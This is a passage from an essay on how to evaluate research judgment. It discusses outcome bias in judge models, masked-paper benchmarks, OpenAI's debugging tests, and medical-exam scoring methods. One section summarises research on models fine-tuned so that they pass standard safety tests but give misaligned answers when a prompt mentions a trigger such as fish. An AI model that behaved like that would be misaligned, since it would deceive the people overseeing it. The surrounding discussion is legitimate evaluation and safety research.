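A reviewer who considers the outcome is not always making a mistake. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research in this area on those grounds. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, summarises their criticism as saying that the studies had failed to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. The criticism rests on Baron and Hershey's 1988 argument that an outcome can be a clue to what only the decision-maker knew. When all we know is that a space shuttle has been lost, it is reasonable to start by supposing that somebody made a bad decision.

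The argument applies to the anesthesiologists, because a case summary leaves out much of what happened in the operating room, and a permanent injury might suggest that the patient went without oxygen for longer than the summary implies. The reviewers did not know that the researchers had invented half of the endings, so some of the 31-point shift could be sound reasoning from incomplete information. The experiment shows that endings change ratings, but not how much of the change is error. The card experiment is more conclusive about error, because the students knew everything their classmate knew.

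Lipshitz replied that the criticism rests on a probabilistic version of a well-known fallacy, affirming the consequent. Bad decisions tend to lead to bad outcomes, but it does not follow that a bad outcome came from a bad decision. As a deduction this is indeed invalid. As a matter of evidence, a bad outcome should still lower our opinion of a decision whenever poor decisions fail more often than good ones. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

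P(good | failure) = P(failure | good) × P(good) / P(failure).

Suppose a reviewer starts 70 percent confident that a researcher's choice was good. The table applies the rule to a debugging choice and a speculative project, using invented success rates.

| Type of choice | Good choices that succeed | Poor choices that succeed | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
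| Debugging | 60% | 30% | 82% | 57% |
| Speculative project | 10% | 5% | 82% | 69% |

In both rows a good choice is twice as likely to succeed as a poor one, so a success raises the reviewer's confidence in the choice by the same amount. A failure lowers that confidence noticeably for the debugging choice but hardly at all for the speculative project, because most speculative projects fail even when they are well chosen. Marking researchers down when speculative projects fail would therefore be a mistake, even where outcomes are legitimate evidence.

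The calculation assumes that the reviewer cannot directly judge whether the choice was good. If the reviewer knows everything the researcher knew, the outcome adds nothing to that judgment. In practice, research logs are incomplete, so outcomes deserve some weight, but Baron and Hershey suspect that people give them too much even then.

Outcomes are much more informative over a series of decisions. With the debugging rates in the table, someone who always chose well would succeed about 12 times in 20, and someone who always chose poorly about 6 times. Chance typically moves each total by only about 2, so twenty results distinguish the two people fairly well, while a single result barely does.

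In a replay evaluation, the argument supports using the outcome to assess the human but barely supports using it to assess the model. The researcher may have had reasons that the log omits, and the failure of A is weak evidence that she had none. The evaluator knows exactly what the model read about the case, so the model has no private information for the outcome to reveal, apart from whatever it learned in training.

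### Whether language models show the same shift

A judge model may share these biases because it learned from text written by people, most of whom knew how the events they described turned out, even though it has no reputation to protect and no need to feel that it saw the failure coming. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. For each bias, they wrote a neutral template and one with an added element meant to trigger the bias. They had GPT-4o fill in the details from 200 management scenarios, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether to go ahead with a Phase 3 trial. With five tests per scenario, there were 1,000 tests for each bias and 30,000 in total. The model under test answered the two versions of each question in separate calls, and the researchers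 scored the difference between its answers.

All 30 biases appeared in at least some of the 20 models, so it is unwise to assume that a judge model is immune. But the test differs from the judge's task. The models read a short, artificial situation and chose a point on a fixed scale, whereas a judge of research reads a long record and compares two proposals. The models are also several generations old.

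Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The hindsight experiment is a version of Fischhoff's design with 90 everyday situations, each followed by two possible outcomes. The model gives the probability of each outcome under four conditions:

1. It reads only the situation.
2. It learns the outcome, with an instruction to set this aside and predict from the situation alone.
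3. It learns the outcome and makes the same retrospective prediction without the instruction to set it aside.
4. It learns the outcome and then answers the original question again.

Jhang measures hindsight bias as the average rise in probability from the first condition to the second. Suppose a model gives 70 percent to milk going sour overnight and 20 percent to the cat drinking it. If it raises the first to 80 percent when told that the milk went sour, and the second to 40 percent when told instead that the cat drank it, the average rise is (10 + 20)/2 = 15 percentage points. The third condition shows whether the instruction makes any difference. In the fourth, the right answer is close to 100 percent because the model has been told what happened.

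The study mainly tested whether a model gives better answers when it offers five weighted estimates instead of one. Across experiments on five kinds of bias, Jhang registered 45 predictions in advance and confirmed 11. Only one confirmed effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set as being of interest, and it was an increase in error in the fourth condition, on gpt-oss-120b. In this error, the model treats an outcome it has just read about as doubtful, which is nearly the opposite of hindsight bias. No confirmed reduction in hindsight bias reached the minimum size, so asking a judge model for several estimates does not look like a dependable remedy.

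Jhang's second condition resembles a setup in which a judge model is shown the outcome and told to ignore it. However, the models estimated the probability of everyday events rather than rating decisions, so the experiment tests for hindsight bias but not outcome bias. The situations also come from a public dataset, so a model may have memorized the answers during training.

Jhang also mentions a study in which Matsuura and colleagues (2026) had language models compare clinical timelines. The models' answers shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight. Of the three studies, this one uses the material most like a research session, since a clinical timeline also records events and choices that lead to a result. Comparing timelines is still quite different from judging whether C was a better next step than A.

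An evaluator could test a judge model on that question more easily than Caplan and colleagues could test physicians. The researchers needed separate sets of cases because a person who has read one ending cannot forget it. A language model keeps nothing from one independent call to the next, so an evaluator who has its verdicts on the full and the cut record can also have it judge a third log, in which A works. Its verdict on the cut record, given without knowledge of the outcome, would be the baseline that the anesthesiologists' experiment lacked.

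## Recovering the hidden half of a finished project

Even a judge who doesn't know how a project ended can mark a sound proposal wrong, because the answer key may list only what one team did. This problem is most serious in tests that hide part of a finished paper and ask a model to fill it in. These tests are easy to build because every paper records a series of choices and nobody has to rerun the experiments.

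*FrontierScience Bench* (Li, Torres-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) took 88 machine learning papers from 2024 and removed the methods, the results and any hints of the methods elsewhere in the text. Four models of that period, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tried to write the missing methods. A jury of models compared each attempt with the original and scored it from 1 to 10. Each of the four models tested averaged between 3 and 3.5.

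Li and colleagues concede that a model's method could work as well as the published one, or better, and still score badly for being different. They also compared the jury with one human evaluator on ten attempts, and the scores differed by about 0.6 points on average. The evaluator gave five attempts a 4 and the other five an 8. The comparison suggests that the jury can tell weak attempts from strong ones, but it doesn't show whether the jury can rank attempts of similar quality.

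### Four safety papers

In August 2026, researchers tried a similar test on follow-up experiments. They showed models the main finding of an AI safety paper and asked which other experiments the paper contained. Choosing follow-ups takes judgment, because a good researcher thinks of the mundane explanations for a result and plans experiments to rule them out. In the training example, someone who thinks the corrupted files caused the crashes should put the files back and see whether the crashes return.

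The test had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 divided each paper into separate claims. The primary claim was the headline finding, supporting claims came from controls and variations, and exploratory claims concerned why the effect occurs.
2. Opus 4.8 then masked every claim except the primary one and edited the abstract, introduction and appendix to remove references to the rest.
3. Seven models read the masked paper and proposed the missing experiments, in lists of up to 4, 16, 32 or 64. Each proposal had to state what to change, what to measure and what the result would establish. Every model produced four lists of each length.
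4. Opus 4.8, now acting as the judge, decided which hidden experiment each proposal matched, if any.

The judge gave credit only when a proposal made the same manipulation as the hidden experiment, at the same level of detail and with a comparable measurement. The proposal did not have to predict the result correctly. A related experiment got no credit, even if it was good, and the judge was told to refuse credit when unsure. A model's score was the number of hidden claims it matched at least once.

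| Paper | Hidden claims | Recovered by at least one model | Average per model, 64 proposals | Best model's average, 64 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 8 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 11 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The third column pools the lists from all seven models, four per model. With 16 proposals per list, the pool contains up to 448 proposals, which was enough to cover all eight claims in Model Spec Midtraining. No single model averaged more than 6.5 of the eight, even with 64 proposals per list.

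The researchers' main finding was that the share of hidden claims recovered varied more across papers than across models. Over 64 proposals, the standard deviation was 15.8 percentage points across papers and 11.2 across models. This result depends on one paper, Conditional Misalignment. On average, models recovered 54, 52, 45 and 22 percent of the hidden claims in the four papers, in the order of the table. Without Conditional Misalignment, the standard deviation falls to about 5 points across papers and is about 12 across models.

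GPT-5.5 did best overall. Surprisingly for a test of research judgment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 outscored Claude Fable 5, a newer and generally more capable model, on all four papers. However, each average comes from four lists, and its 95 percent interval often extends one or two claims in either direction, so many of the gaps between models could be due to chance.

Exploratory claims were harder for some models than for others. Opus 4.8 recovered about 1 of the 8 exploratory claims on average, but 13 of the 28 others. GPT-5.5 recovered about 4 of the 8 and 17 of the 28, a much smaller difference. Most of its exploratory successes came from a single paper.

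### Good proposals that scored nothing

Conditional Misalignment studies models fine-tuned (trained further) on a small dataset that mixes harmless recipes with poisonous fish recipes. The models gave acceptable answers to standard safety questions but misaligned ones when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea.

Five of the paper's seven hidden claims concern inoculation prompting, in which developers include an instruction to behave badly in the training examples so that the model is less likely to behave badly without it. The paper reports that a model trained this way can pass a standard safety test and still misbehave when given the right cue. None of the seven models suggested inoculation prompting.

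They had other ideas, which the researchers running the test considered perfectly good:

- Opus 4.8 proposed varying how closely a prompt relates to fish, from the exact words in the training data to unrelated topics. This would show whether the trigger works like a password or weakens gradually.
- GPT-5.5 proposed reversing the dataset, so that the fish recipes are safe and the others are poisonous, to see whether the effect depends on fish at all.
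- Sonnet 4.6 proposed giving the model to testers who have not seen the training data and checking whether they can find the trigger.

None of these earned credit, though a developer deciding whether to release such a model might well want Sonnet's experiment before any in the paper.

The researchers then revealed one of the claims about inoculation prompting and ran GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 again, 35 times in all. About a quarter of the runs produced the closest remaining experiment, which repeats the same setup on the paper's other harmful dataset. No run produced either of the two hardest claims. The low score is therefore only partly due to the models not thinking of the topic.

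According to the researchers, the scores can be read as measuring either how well each model predicts what alignment researchers put in their papers or something about the papers themselves. If every model misses much of a paper, its authors may have used a kind of judgment that is hard for models to learn. The first reading fits the prompt better, since the models were told to list the experiments the authors had most likely done.

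Using hard-to-predict choices in papers to test research judgment assumes that the choices are hard to predict because they show good judgment. They may instead be arbitrary or reflect the team's history. Conditional Misalignment shares most of its authors with an earlier, well-known study of how narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned. Its experiments probably owed something to that earlier work, and the masked paper does not give a model that history.

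### Whether the models had seen the papers

The researchers checked for leakage by showing each model the masked text and asking whether it recognised the paper. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 answered that they recognised Alignment Pretraining and could recall its hidden experiments, so the researchers excluded both models from the count of claims recovered from that paper.

A commenter who was building a similar benchmark objected that the two weaker models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, could not have recognised the paper. It came out in December 2025, two months after Haiku 4.5 was released, and Sonnet 4.6 has a stated knowledge cutoff of May 2025. This is conclusive for Haiku but weaker for Sonnet, whose training data may run past the stated cutoff. The researchers accepted the correction and suggested that both models' reports of recognising the paper were hallucinated.

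They then gave the models only the titles and asked for the authors' surnames. No model named any of Alignment Pretraining's six authors. Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each named four of Conditional Misalignment's five, but a model could guess those four from the earlier study. These three also recovered fewer of the paper's claims than Sonnet 4.6, which named none of them. If the three had memorized the paper, they would presumably have mentioned inoculation prompting.

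The commenter recommended asking a model for everything it remembers about a paper's findings, then asking the same of a model too old to have seen the paper. The older model's answers would show how much a model can guess. Both sides agreed that memorization had probably not affected the results. If so, Sonnet and Haiku belong in the count for Alignment Pretraining, and including them could raise the count above seven of nine claims but could not lower it.

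The commenter was more concerned about the small samples and whether the setup showed the models' full ability. The commenter also doubted that most papers consist of a headline finding followed by predictable support. One well-known paper, on emotion concepts in language models, could have justifiably gone in so many directions that the commenter found it hard to grade a model's suggestions. The commenter's own benchmark focused on experiments that almost any team would have to run to establish the main claim.

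### The arithmetic of a single recorded path

Suppose that 40 follow-up experiments would be sound, and the paper ran 8 of them. A model proposes 16 different experiments, all sound, which it in effect picks at random from the 40. Each of the paper's 8 has a 16/40 = 0.4 chance of being among the model's 16, so on average the model matches

8 × 0.4 = 3.2

of them. It scores 40 percent without having made a single bad proposal.

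A model that makes *m* of *N* possible sound proposals recovers *m*/*N* of the hidden experiments on average, however many the paper ran. If *N* is 40, the expected score is 10 percent with 4 proposals and 80 percent with 32, even though the model's judgment is equally good in both cases.

The number of matches also depends on luck. On about 8 percent of papers, the model with 16 sound proposals would match one hidden experiment or none, and on about 15 percent it would match five or more. An evaluator with four papers could easily mistake this variation for a difference in how predictable the papers are.

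The score can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model makes ten worthless proposals and six that happen to be in the paper. It scores 75 percent, well ahead of the model whose proposals were all sound. The August test had no penalty for bad proposals, so a long list could only help. But a real researcher has to spend resources on each experiment, and much of research judgment is deciding which ones to leave out.

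Short lists are more informative for this reason. With only four proposals, GPT-5.5 recovered an average of 2.2 of the 8 hidden claims in Model Spec Midtraining, or 28 percent. If there were 40 sound follow-up experiments to that paper, choosing four at random would recover 10 percent on average, so GPT-5.5 may share the researchers' sense of what to do first. But if there are only about 14, random choice would do as well as GPT-5.5. Nobody has counted them, so we can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

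The number of hidden claims depends on which model divides up the paper. The researchers had GPT-5.5 repeat the first step on some papers, and it found 1.2 to 1.5 times as many claims as Opus 4.8, mostly because it split them more finely. The same proposed experiments could therefore get a different percentage under each division.

### How far competent researchers diverge

The figure of 40 is invented, but there is good evidence that competent researchers make different choices even with much less freedom. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on football players and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). Twenty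 teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs about the answer readily explained why their results differed, and neither did other analysts' ratings of the quality of each approach. The spread therefore does not seem to come from a few weak teams.

For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way. Most teams reached the same conclusion on four of the hypotheses. On the other five, 21 to 37 percent of teams reported a significant result.

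These numbers show how one competent team would score if another team's work were the answer key. Two of the 29 teams picked at random would agree 56 percent of the time on whether the red card effect was significant. Two random brain-scan teams would agree between 53 and 66 percent of the time on the five disputed hypotheses. These were yes-or-no questions, so random guesses would agree half the time. If the judge required identical methods, each of the 70 brain-scan teams would score zero against every other.

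The teams in both studies had a fixed question and fixed data. Researchers choosing their next experiment have neither, so they probably diverge further, although some follow-ups are so obvious that nearly everyone would run them. Giving the masked-paper test to researchers who had not read Conditional Misalignment could measure this directly, but the August test included no such comparison. The models' score of two out of seven hidden claims would be no sign of poor judgment if these researchers also recovered two, but it would be much more worrying if they recovered five.

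### Rediscovering unpublished insights

Using unpublished work avoids most of the dispute over memorization. One such test is the task mentioned earlier, in which Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights and Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. According to Anthropic's system card, an unnamed outside partner ran the test on an early version of Mythos Preview.

No person attempted the same task, so there is no direct human score. The testers estimated, based on people's work on a simplified version, that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement the insights Mythos Preview found. The model had too little time to run many experiments, and Anthropic considers the result a lower bound on what the model could do.

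Unlike the models in the August test, Mythos Preview could try out its ideas. The task also had a clear measure of success and gave quick feedback, which Anthropic warns may make it especially suitable for automation. Under these conditions, a model can do well by testing many ideas and keeping the ones that work. The testers found that Mythos Preview debugged failures successfully but judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. They blamed these faults and the time limit for its failure to find the fifth insight.

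The difference between four insights and two is suggestive but small. If we distributed the two models' six rediscoveries at random over the ten opportunities, Mythos Preview would get at least four of them 26 percent of the time. The testers also reported, based on reading the model's work as well as on the count, that it was a significant step up in usefulness for research.

The key still records only what one team did, so a model that improved the system in a sixth way, one the partner had not thought of, would get no credit for it in the count. But the testers could at least see that the sixth idea worked, because the task measured performance directly. The August test had no such check, because nobody ran the proposals about fish recipes.

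It can also be hard to tell whose insight a result contains. When Anthropic followed up early staff reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, it found that in some cases the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified. In a rediscovery test, the evaluator needs to check how much of each insight the task description already contains.

### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

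OpenAI built a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A from 20 research and engineering bottlenecks in its own work. Each one took a team more than a day to solve and delayed a major project by at least a day. Examples include an unexpected drop in performance, a strange training metric and a subtle bug. The model receives the code and the records of past runs, and has one attempt to diagnose and explain the cause.

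Scores were very low. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2-Codex scored highest, at 8.33 percent, equivalent to fewer than two problems in 20. In the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of three models, at 5.8 percent. The newer models had apparently made no progress.

There are no later scores because OpenAI dropped the test when it released GPT-5.6, saying that some of the problems were "not solvable under test conditions" and that this made the results harder to interpret. It did not say how many. If half of the 20 problems were impossible, the score on the other 10 would have been about 17 percent instead of 8.

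The company had solved all of these problems, so its answers may well have been correct. But its researchers could have run new experiments, asked colleagues about a recent change or looked at systems the test did not include. A model with only the saved files might be unable to identify the cause, however good its judgment. This is the same difficulty as reconstructing what the researcher in the training example knew when she chose A. Before using such a problem, an evaluator could ask an experienced researcher who had not worked on it to solve it from the saved files alone.

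OpenAI now relies on a similar test, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which uses 41 real bugs from the company's experiments. The bugs originally took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5 percent, according to the OpenAI card that gave 5.8 percent as the best result on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 78.05 percent for Astra, equivalent to solving 32 of the 41 bugs. That is still below the level the company treats as a sign of "High" capability, its term for a model equivalent to a strong mid-career research engineer.

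The large gap between GPT-5.5's results on the two tests could mean that the 20 bottlenecks were harder, that many were impossible, or that the graders applied different standards. Anyone relying only on OpenAI-Proof Q&A in early 2026 would have concluded that models could hardly diagnose research problems.

### Why a bug suits a single key

Suppose three engineers investigate the failed training run. One starts with the learning rate, another with the data and the third with the machines. If all three are competent and have enough time, they should all find the corrupted files. An evaluator who scores only the diagnosis gives each full credit, although only one started in the right place.

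In the notation above, *N* is 1, so a sound answer always matches the key, and a low score means the model missed the cause or could not have found it. When the question is which experiment to run next, the three engineers have no reason to agree, and *N* is at least 3.

The evaluator can also check a diagnosis by removing the corrupted files to see whether the run succeeds, then putting them back to see whether it fails again. No comparable experiment shows that testing inoculation prompting was the right next step after the fish recipes. For choices like this, the evaluator needs people to say which proposals are reasonable. Examiners in medicine have developed ways to give partial credit based on how many experts choose each answer.

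Some bugs do not have a single cause. A run may have failed only because the files were corrupt and the learning rate was high, so fixing either would have saved it. A cause can also have several correct descriptions. One engineer might blame the corrupted files and another the copying script that corrupted them, and a strict judge model could reject one of these answers. In a rough analysis of how GPT-5.5's success varied with task length, OpenAI counted as a success any help that would have got the researcher moving again, including a partial explanation. That standard avoids penalising a model for its wording, but it also gives credit for incomplete explanations.

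As with CoBench, the main drawback of scoring only the diagnosis is that most of the choices leading up to it go unscored. An evaluator could recover some of this information by recording how many experiments each model runs before it finds the cause, or by limiting that number.

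## Medical examinations that had to credit more than one right answer

Medical examiners have had to score questions with several reasonable answers since the 1960s, when they began using simulated cases on paper called patient management problems. A candidate read a patient's first complaint, then chose what to ask, test or prescribe, and each choice earned or lost points. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2019) explain in *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* that examiners treated the total as a measure of clinical reasoning.

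### Scoring every step

The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialists, scored its patient management problems by having a committee put every option in a case into one of six categories, each with a weight (Norcini, Swanson and colleagues, 1985, *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem*).

| Committee's category | Typical weight |
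|---|---|
| Indicated and essential | 10 |
| Indicated but not essential | 5 |
| Neither indicated nor contraindicated | 0 |
| Not indicated but not harmful | −2 |
| Not indicated, and expensive or somewhat dangerous | −6 |
| Not indicated and dangerous | −12 |

A candidate's raw score on a case was the sum of the weights of all the options they chose. Many different sets of choices could therefore earn a good score, but the weights favoured thoroughness. In a case with 5 essential options, 8 useful ones and 10 that are pointless but harmless, an experienced doctor might recognise the disease early, pick the 5 essential options and one useful one, and score 50 + 5 = 55. A trainee who has no idea what is wrong could score higher by picking all 23 options, nearly four times as many, for a total of 50 + 40 − 20 = 70.

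Doubling the penalty for pointless tests would lower the trainee's score to 50 and put the two in the right order. But the committee would then need a reason to choose that penalty over another, and Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth report that experts who worked through the same problem took different routes and gave different credit to each decision. A candidate's score therefore depended partly on who had written the scoring key.

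Performance on one case also hardly predicted performance on the next. The correlation between cases was only about 0.1 to 0.2, because a doctor's skill depends heavily on knowledge of the particular disease. An examination can make up for this by using more cases. If *r* is the average correlation between two cases, the reliability of a test with *k* cases (how consistently it would rank the same people if it used different cases, from 0 to 1) is

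R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The Board's 1980 examination had 16 patient management problems, which took six hours and had a reliability of 0.72. That implies an *r* of about 0.14, so the Board would have needed about 56 problems and 21 hours to reach 0.90. Its multiple-choice questions reached 0.92 in under seven and a half hours, and adding the patient management problems lowered the overall reliability slightly, to 0.91.

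The long cases seem to have measured little that multiple-choice questions missed, which makes the time they took harder to justify. Norcini and colleagues estimated that the two sets of scores would have correlated at between 0.86 and 0.93 if both had been perfectly reliable. They also compared the scores with ratings by the directors of the candidates' training programmes. Patient management problems alone accounted for between 3 and 13 percent of what the examination could explain about those ratings, though the researchers allowed that a better measure of competence might have given a different result. *An evaluation of a computer simulation in the assessment of physician competence* (Norcini, Meskauskas and colleagues, 1986) found that a simulation in which doctors typed questions to a virtual patient was as valid as multiple-choice questions but less reliable.

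The same formula is a reason to be cautious about replay evaluations that use a few long projects. If research projects vary as much as clinical cases do, a test with four of them, like the August 2026 test on safety papers, would have a reliability of only about 0.39. An evaluator with a fixed budget would probably learn more from one decision point in each of fifty projects than from fifty decision points in one project.

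### Scoring only the steps that matter

Examiners turned to shorter formats. Georges Bordage and Gordon Page proposed one of them, the key-features problem, as an alternative to patient management problems in a 1987 paper (cited in van der Vleuten, 1996, *The assessment of professional competence*). Candidates read a short scenario and answer questions only about the few steps that are critical to resolving the case. They get no marks for ordering extra tests. The experts who write the key only have to agree on those few steps, and an examination can cover many more cases in the same time.

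A key-features problem about the failed training run might include a log in which every crash comes just after the program reads the same file. The test-taker has to say what to check first, and most engineers would say the file. The score doesn't depend on whether they would check the learning rate or the machines next.

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth consider the format valid for testing clinical decisions, which usually have one or a few defensible answers. They think reasoning is harder to test because it can take several good directions depending on the situation. Key-features problems deal with disagreement by leaving out the steps that experts dispute. An evaluator of research judgment may want to keep those steps, since experts often disagree about which of several plausible experiments to choose.

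### Credit in proportion to expert votes

The script concordance test keeps the disputed steps and uses the experts' disagreement to score them. Bernard Charlin and collaborators developed it in 2000, according to *Constructing a question bank based on script concordance approach*. A "script" is the organised knowledge of an illness that an experienced doctor draws on when a case looks familiar. Each question gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new piece of information, and asks how the information changes the hypothesis. In an example from *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018), the examinee is considering a stroke in a 63-year-old woman with weakness on her left side, then learns that she uses an oestrogen cream every day. The answers run from −2 (the hypothesis is ruled out or almost ruled out) through 0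 (no more or less likely) to +2 (certain or almost certain).

A panel of experts answers the same questions without having to agree. The most popular answer earns full credit, and any other answer earns its number of votes divided by the votes for the most popular one.

For example, an evaluator asks 15 engineers to imagine that they suspect the learning rate in the training run and then find a warning about an unreadable file.

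| Answer about the learning-rate hypothesis | Votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2, ruled out or almost ruled out | 2 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| −1, less likely | 9 | 9/9 = 1 |
| 0, no more or less likely | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| +1 or +2, more likely or certain | 0 | 0 |

Evaluators could score proposed actions the same way. If 9 engineers would check the data first, 4 would lower the learning rate and 2 would try other machines, a proposal to try other machines would score 2/9, or 0.22, instead of zero.

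The percentages are easy to misread because the panel's own members do not score 100. In the example, they average (9 × 1 + 4 × 0.44 + 2 × 0.22)/15, or about 75 percent. To score 100 percent on a whole test, someone would have to choose the panel's most popular answer to every question, and perhaps none of the experts did. A system that was good at guessing the most popular answer could therefore outscore every expert on the panel without having better judgment than any of them.

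### How large a panel

With few experts, the scoring key depends too much on who happens to be on the panel. If two of the nine engineers in the majority had voted 0 instead, the votes would have been 7 and 6, and the credit for answering 0 would have risen from 0.44 to 0.86. Lubarsky and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends at least 15 panel members for high-stakes examinations and found that reliability dropped severely with fewer than 10. The three tests they studied had panels of 16 to 42 and reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.90. *Constructing a question bank* cites a finding by Gagnon and colleagues that tests worked best with 25 cases of three questions each.

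The experts' seniority seems to matter less. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* compared panels drawn from 75 experts, using the answers of 935 students. The difference in students' scores between more and less experienced panels was statistically significant but small. This is useful for anyone assembling a panel to rate AI safety proposals, since senior researchers are scarce.

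A larger panel makes the answer key more stable but does not remove errors that its members share, such as overrating the learning rate as a cause of crashes.

### Scoring well without good judgment

Matthew Lineberry, Clarence Kreiter and Georges Bordage published the best-known criticism of script concordance tests in 2013. According to Lubarsky and colleagues, the three reanalysed an existing test and found that an imaginary examinee who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the real examinees.

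Lubarsky and colleagues, who defend the format, replied that the test had a panel of only eight members. They repeated the calculation on three tests with larger panels.

| Test | Medical students' average | Residents' average | Answering 0 every time | Answering at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 51.6 | 71.2 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 63.6 | 70.3 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | (none took it) | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

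Residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, scored well above the imaginary examinee on all three tests, so the result was less damaging than the one from 2013. But in radiation oncology, someone who answered 0 to every question without reading it would have matched the average medical student. Lubarsky and colleagues concede that this is a significant threat to the test's validity, although they found no sign that any real examinee had tried it.

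The trick works because 0 is the best answer to some questions and one point away from the best answer to many others. When most experts choose −1 or +1, a few usually choose 0, so 0 earns partial credit either way.

Avoiding the ends of the scale can raise a score for a similar reason. Suppose two examinees have the same medical knowledge, and both know that a finding counts against the hypothesis but not how strongly. On half of such questions the panel gives 9 votes to −1, 4 to −2 and 2 to 0, and on the other half it gives 8 to −2, 6 to −1 and 1 to 0. The examinee who always answers −1 averages (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.88, while the one who always answers −2 averages (0.44 + 1)/2 = 0.72.

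The defenders propose to fix both problems by choosing questions carefully. In the radiation oncology test, Lubarsky and colleagues removed questions on which 0 was the panel's most popular answer. Once these made up less than 7 percent of the test, answering 0 throughout scored more than two standard deviations below the average, and reliability fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. They also cite work by See, Tan and Lim, who found that avoiding −2 and +2 no longer gave an advantage when one of them was the most popular answer on half of the questions. However, removing questions whose answer is 0 means the test measures much less of a doctor's ability to recognise irrelevant information, which is a large part of good judgment.

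*Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* reports that Lineberry and colleagues recommended a three-point scale instead of a five-point one, which would stop a preference for mild or strong answers from affecting the score. But guessing earns a higher score on a three-point scale. On the three tests, random answers scored 44 to 54 percent with three points and 36 to 43 percent with five.

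A more basic criticism is that partial credit treats every expert's vote as a reasonable opinion, when some votes may be errors. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* describes a medical school that used the format in a real examination and rejected a surprising number of seemingly good questions because the panel disagreed. Staff reviewed these questions and found that a few experts had clicked the wrong answer, that some questions were ambiguous, and that on others "some 'experts' are simply wrong". In the training example, the answer −2 earns 0.22 whether the two engineers who chose it know something the rest do not or misread the question.

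Asking for reasons would help tell these apart. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had 209 medical students explain their answers in writing and compared the explanations with the panel's, to see how often credit had gone to sound reasoning. An evaluator could also ask the panel for reasons, and drop votes that rest on a mistake before calculating the credit. The evaluator should do this before seeing any model's answers, since it would be tempting to find fault with votes that count against a favoured model.

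Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth are also concerned that the questions encourage examinees to think in different directions while the scoring rewards them for agreeing with the panel, a point they again trace to Lineberry and colleagues. Partial credit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an examinee with a sound idea that none of the 15 experts had still gets zero.

### Rating the whole performance

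The methods described so far score each step separately. But a test that is sensible on its own may be wasteful after three others, and the right treatment may be useless if it comes too late. In 1989 and 1990 the US National Board of Medical Examiners ran large field trials of a computer simulation that took more of this into account. Candidates typed their requests without seeing a list of options, and the computer matched what they typed against 3,000 actions it could recognise. *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations* explains that a committee specified which actions were essential and which a candidate should avoid, with partial credit for acting promptly and in a sensible order.

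This was still a committee's key. For the simulations in the US licensing examination, the Board later based the scoring on expert ratings of whole performances. Physicians read the full record of what a sample of candidates had done on a case, and when, and rated each performance as a whole. A regression then estimated how much each type of action had contributed to the ratings, and the Board could use the resulting formula to score everyone else. In simplified form, the formula is

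predicted rating = b₀ + b₁ × (essential actions) + b₂ × (useful actions) + b₃ × (pointless or risky actions) + b₄ × (timeliness),

where the ratings determine the weights, b₀ to b₄.

If the physicians' ratings imply weights of 0.8 for an essential action, 0.1 for a useful one and −0.15 for a pointless one, the experienced doctor from the first example scores 5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 4.1, leaving aside timeliness and the constant. The trainee scores 5 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.15 = 3.3. The doctor now comes out ahead. The physicians only had to recognise a good performance when they read it, and no committee had to decide in advance how many pointless tests cancel out an essential one.

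An evaluator could do the same for research by having experts rate complete debugging sessions and then fitting a formula, or a judge model, to their ratings. The result would copy the raters' prejudices as well as their wisdom. It would be least trustworthy on an approach that none of the rated sessions had taken, because the ratings wouldn't show how the experts would have valued it. If the raters could see whether each session succeeded, the result would also include their outcome bias.

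### Language models take the test

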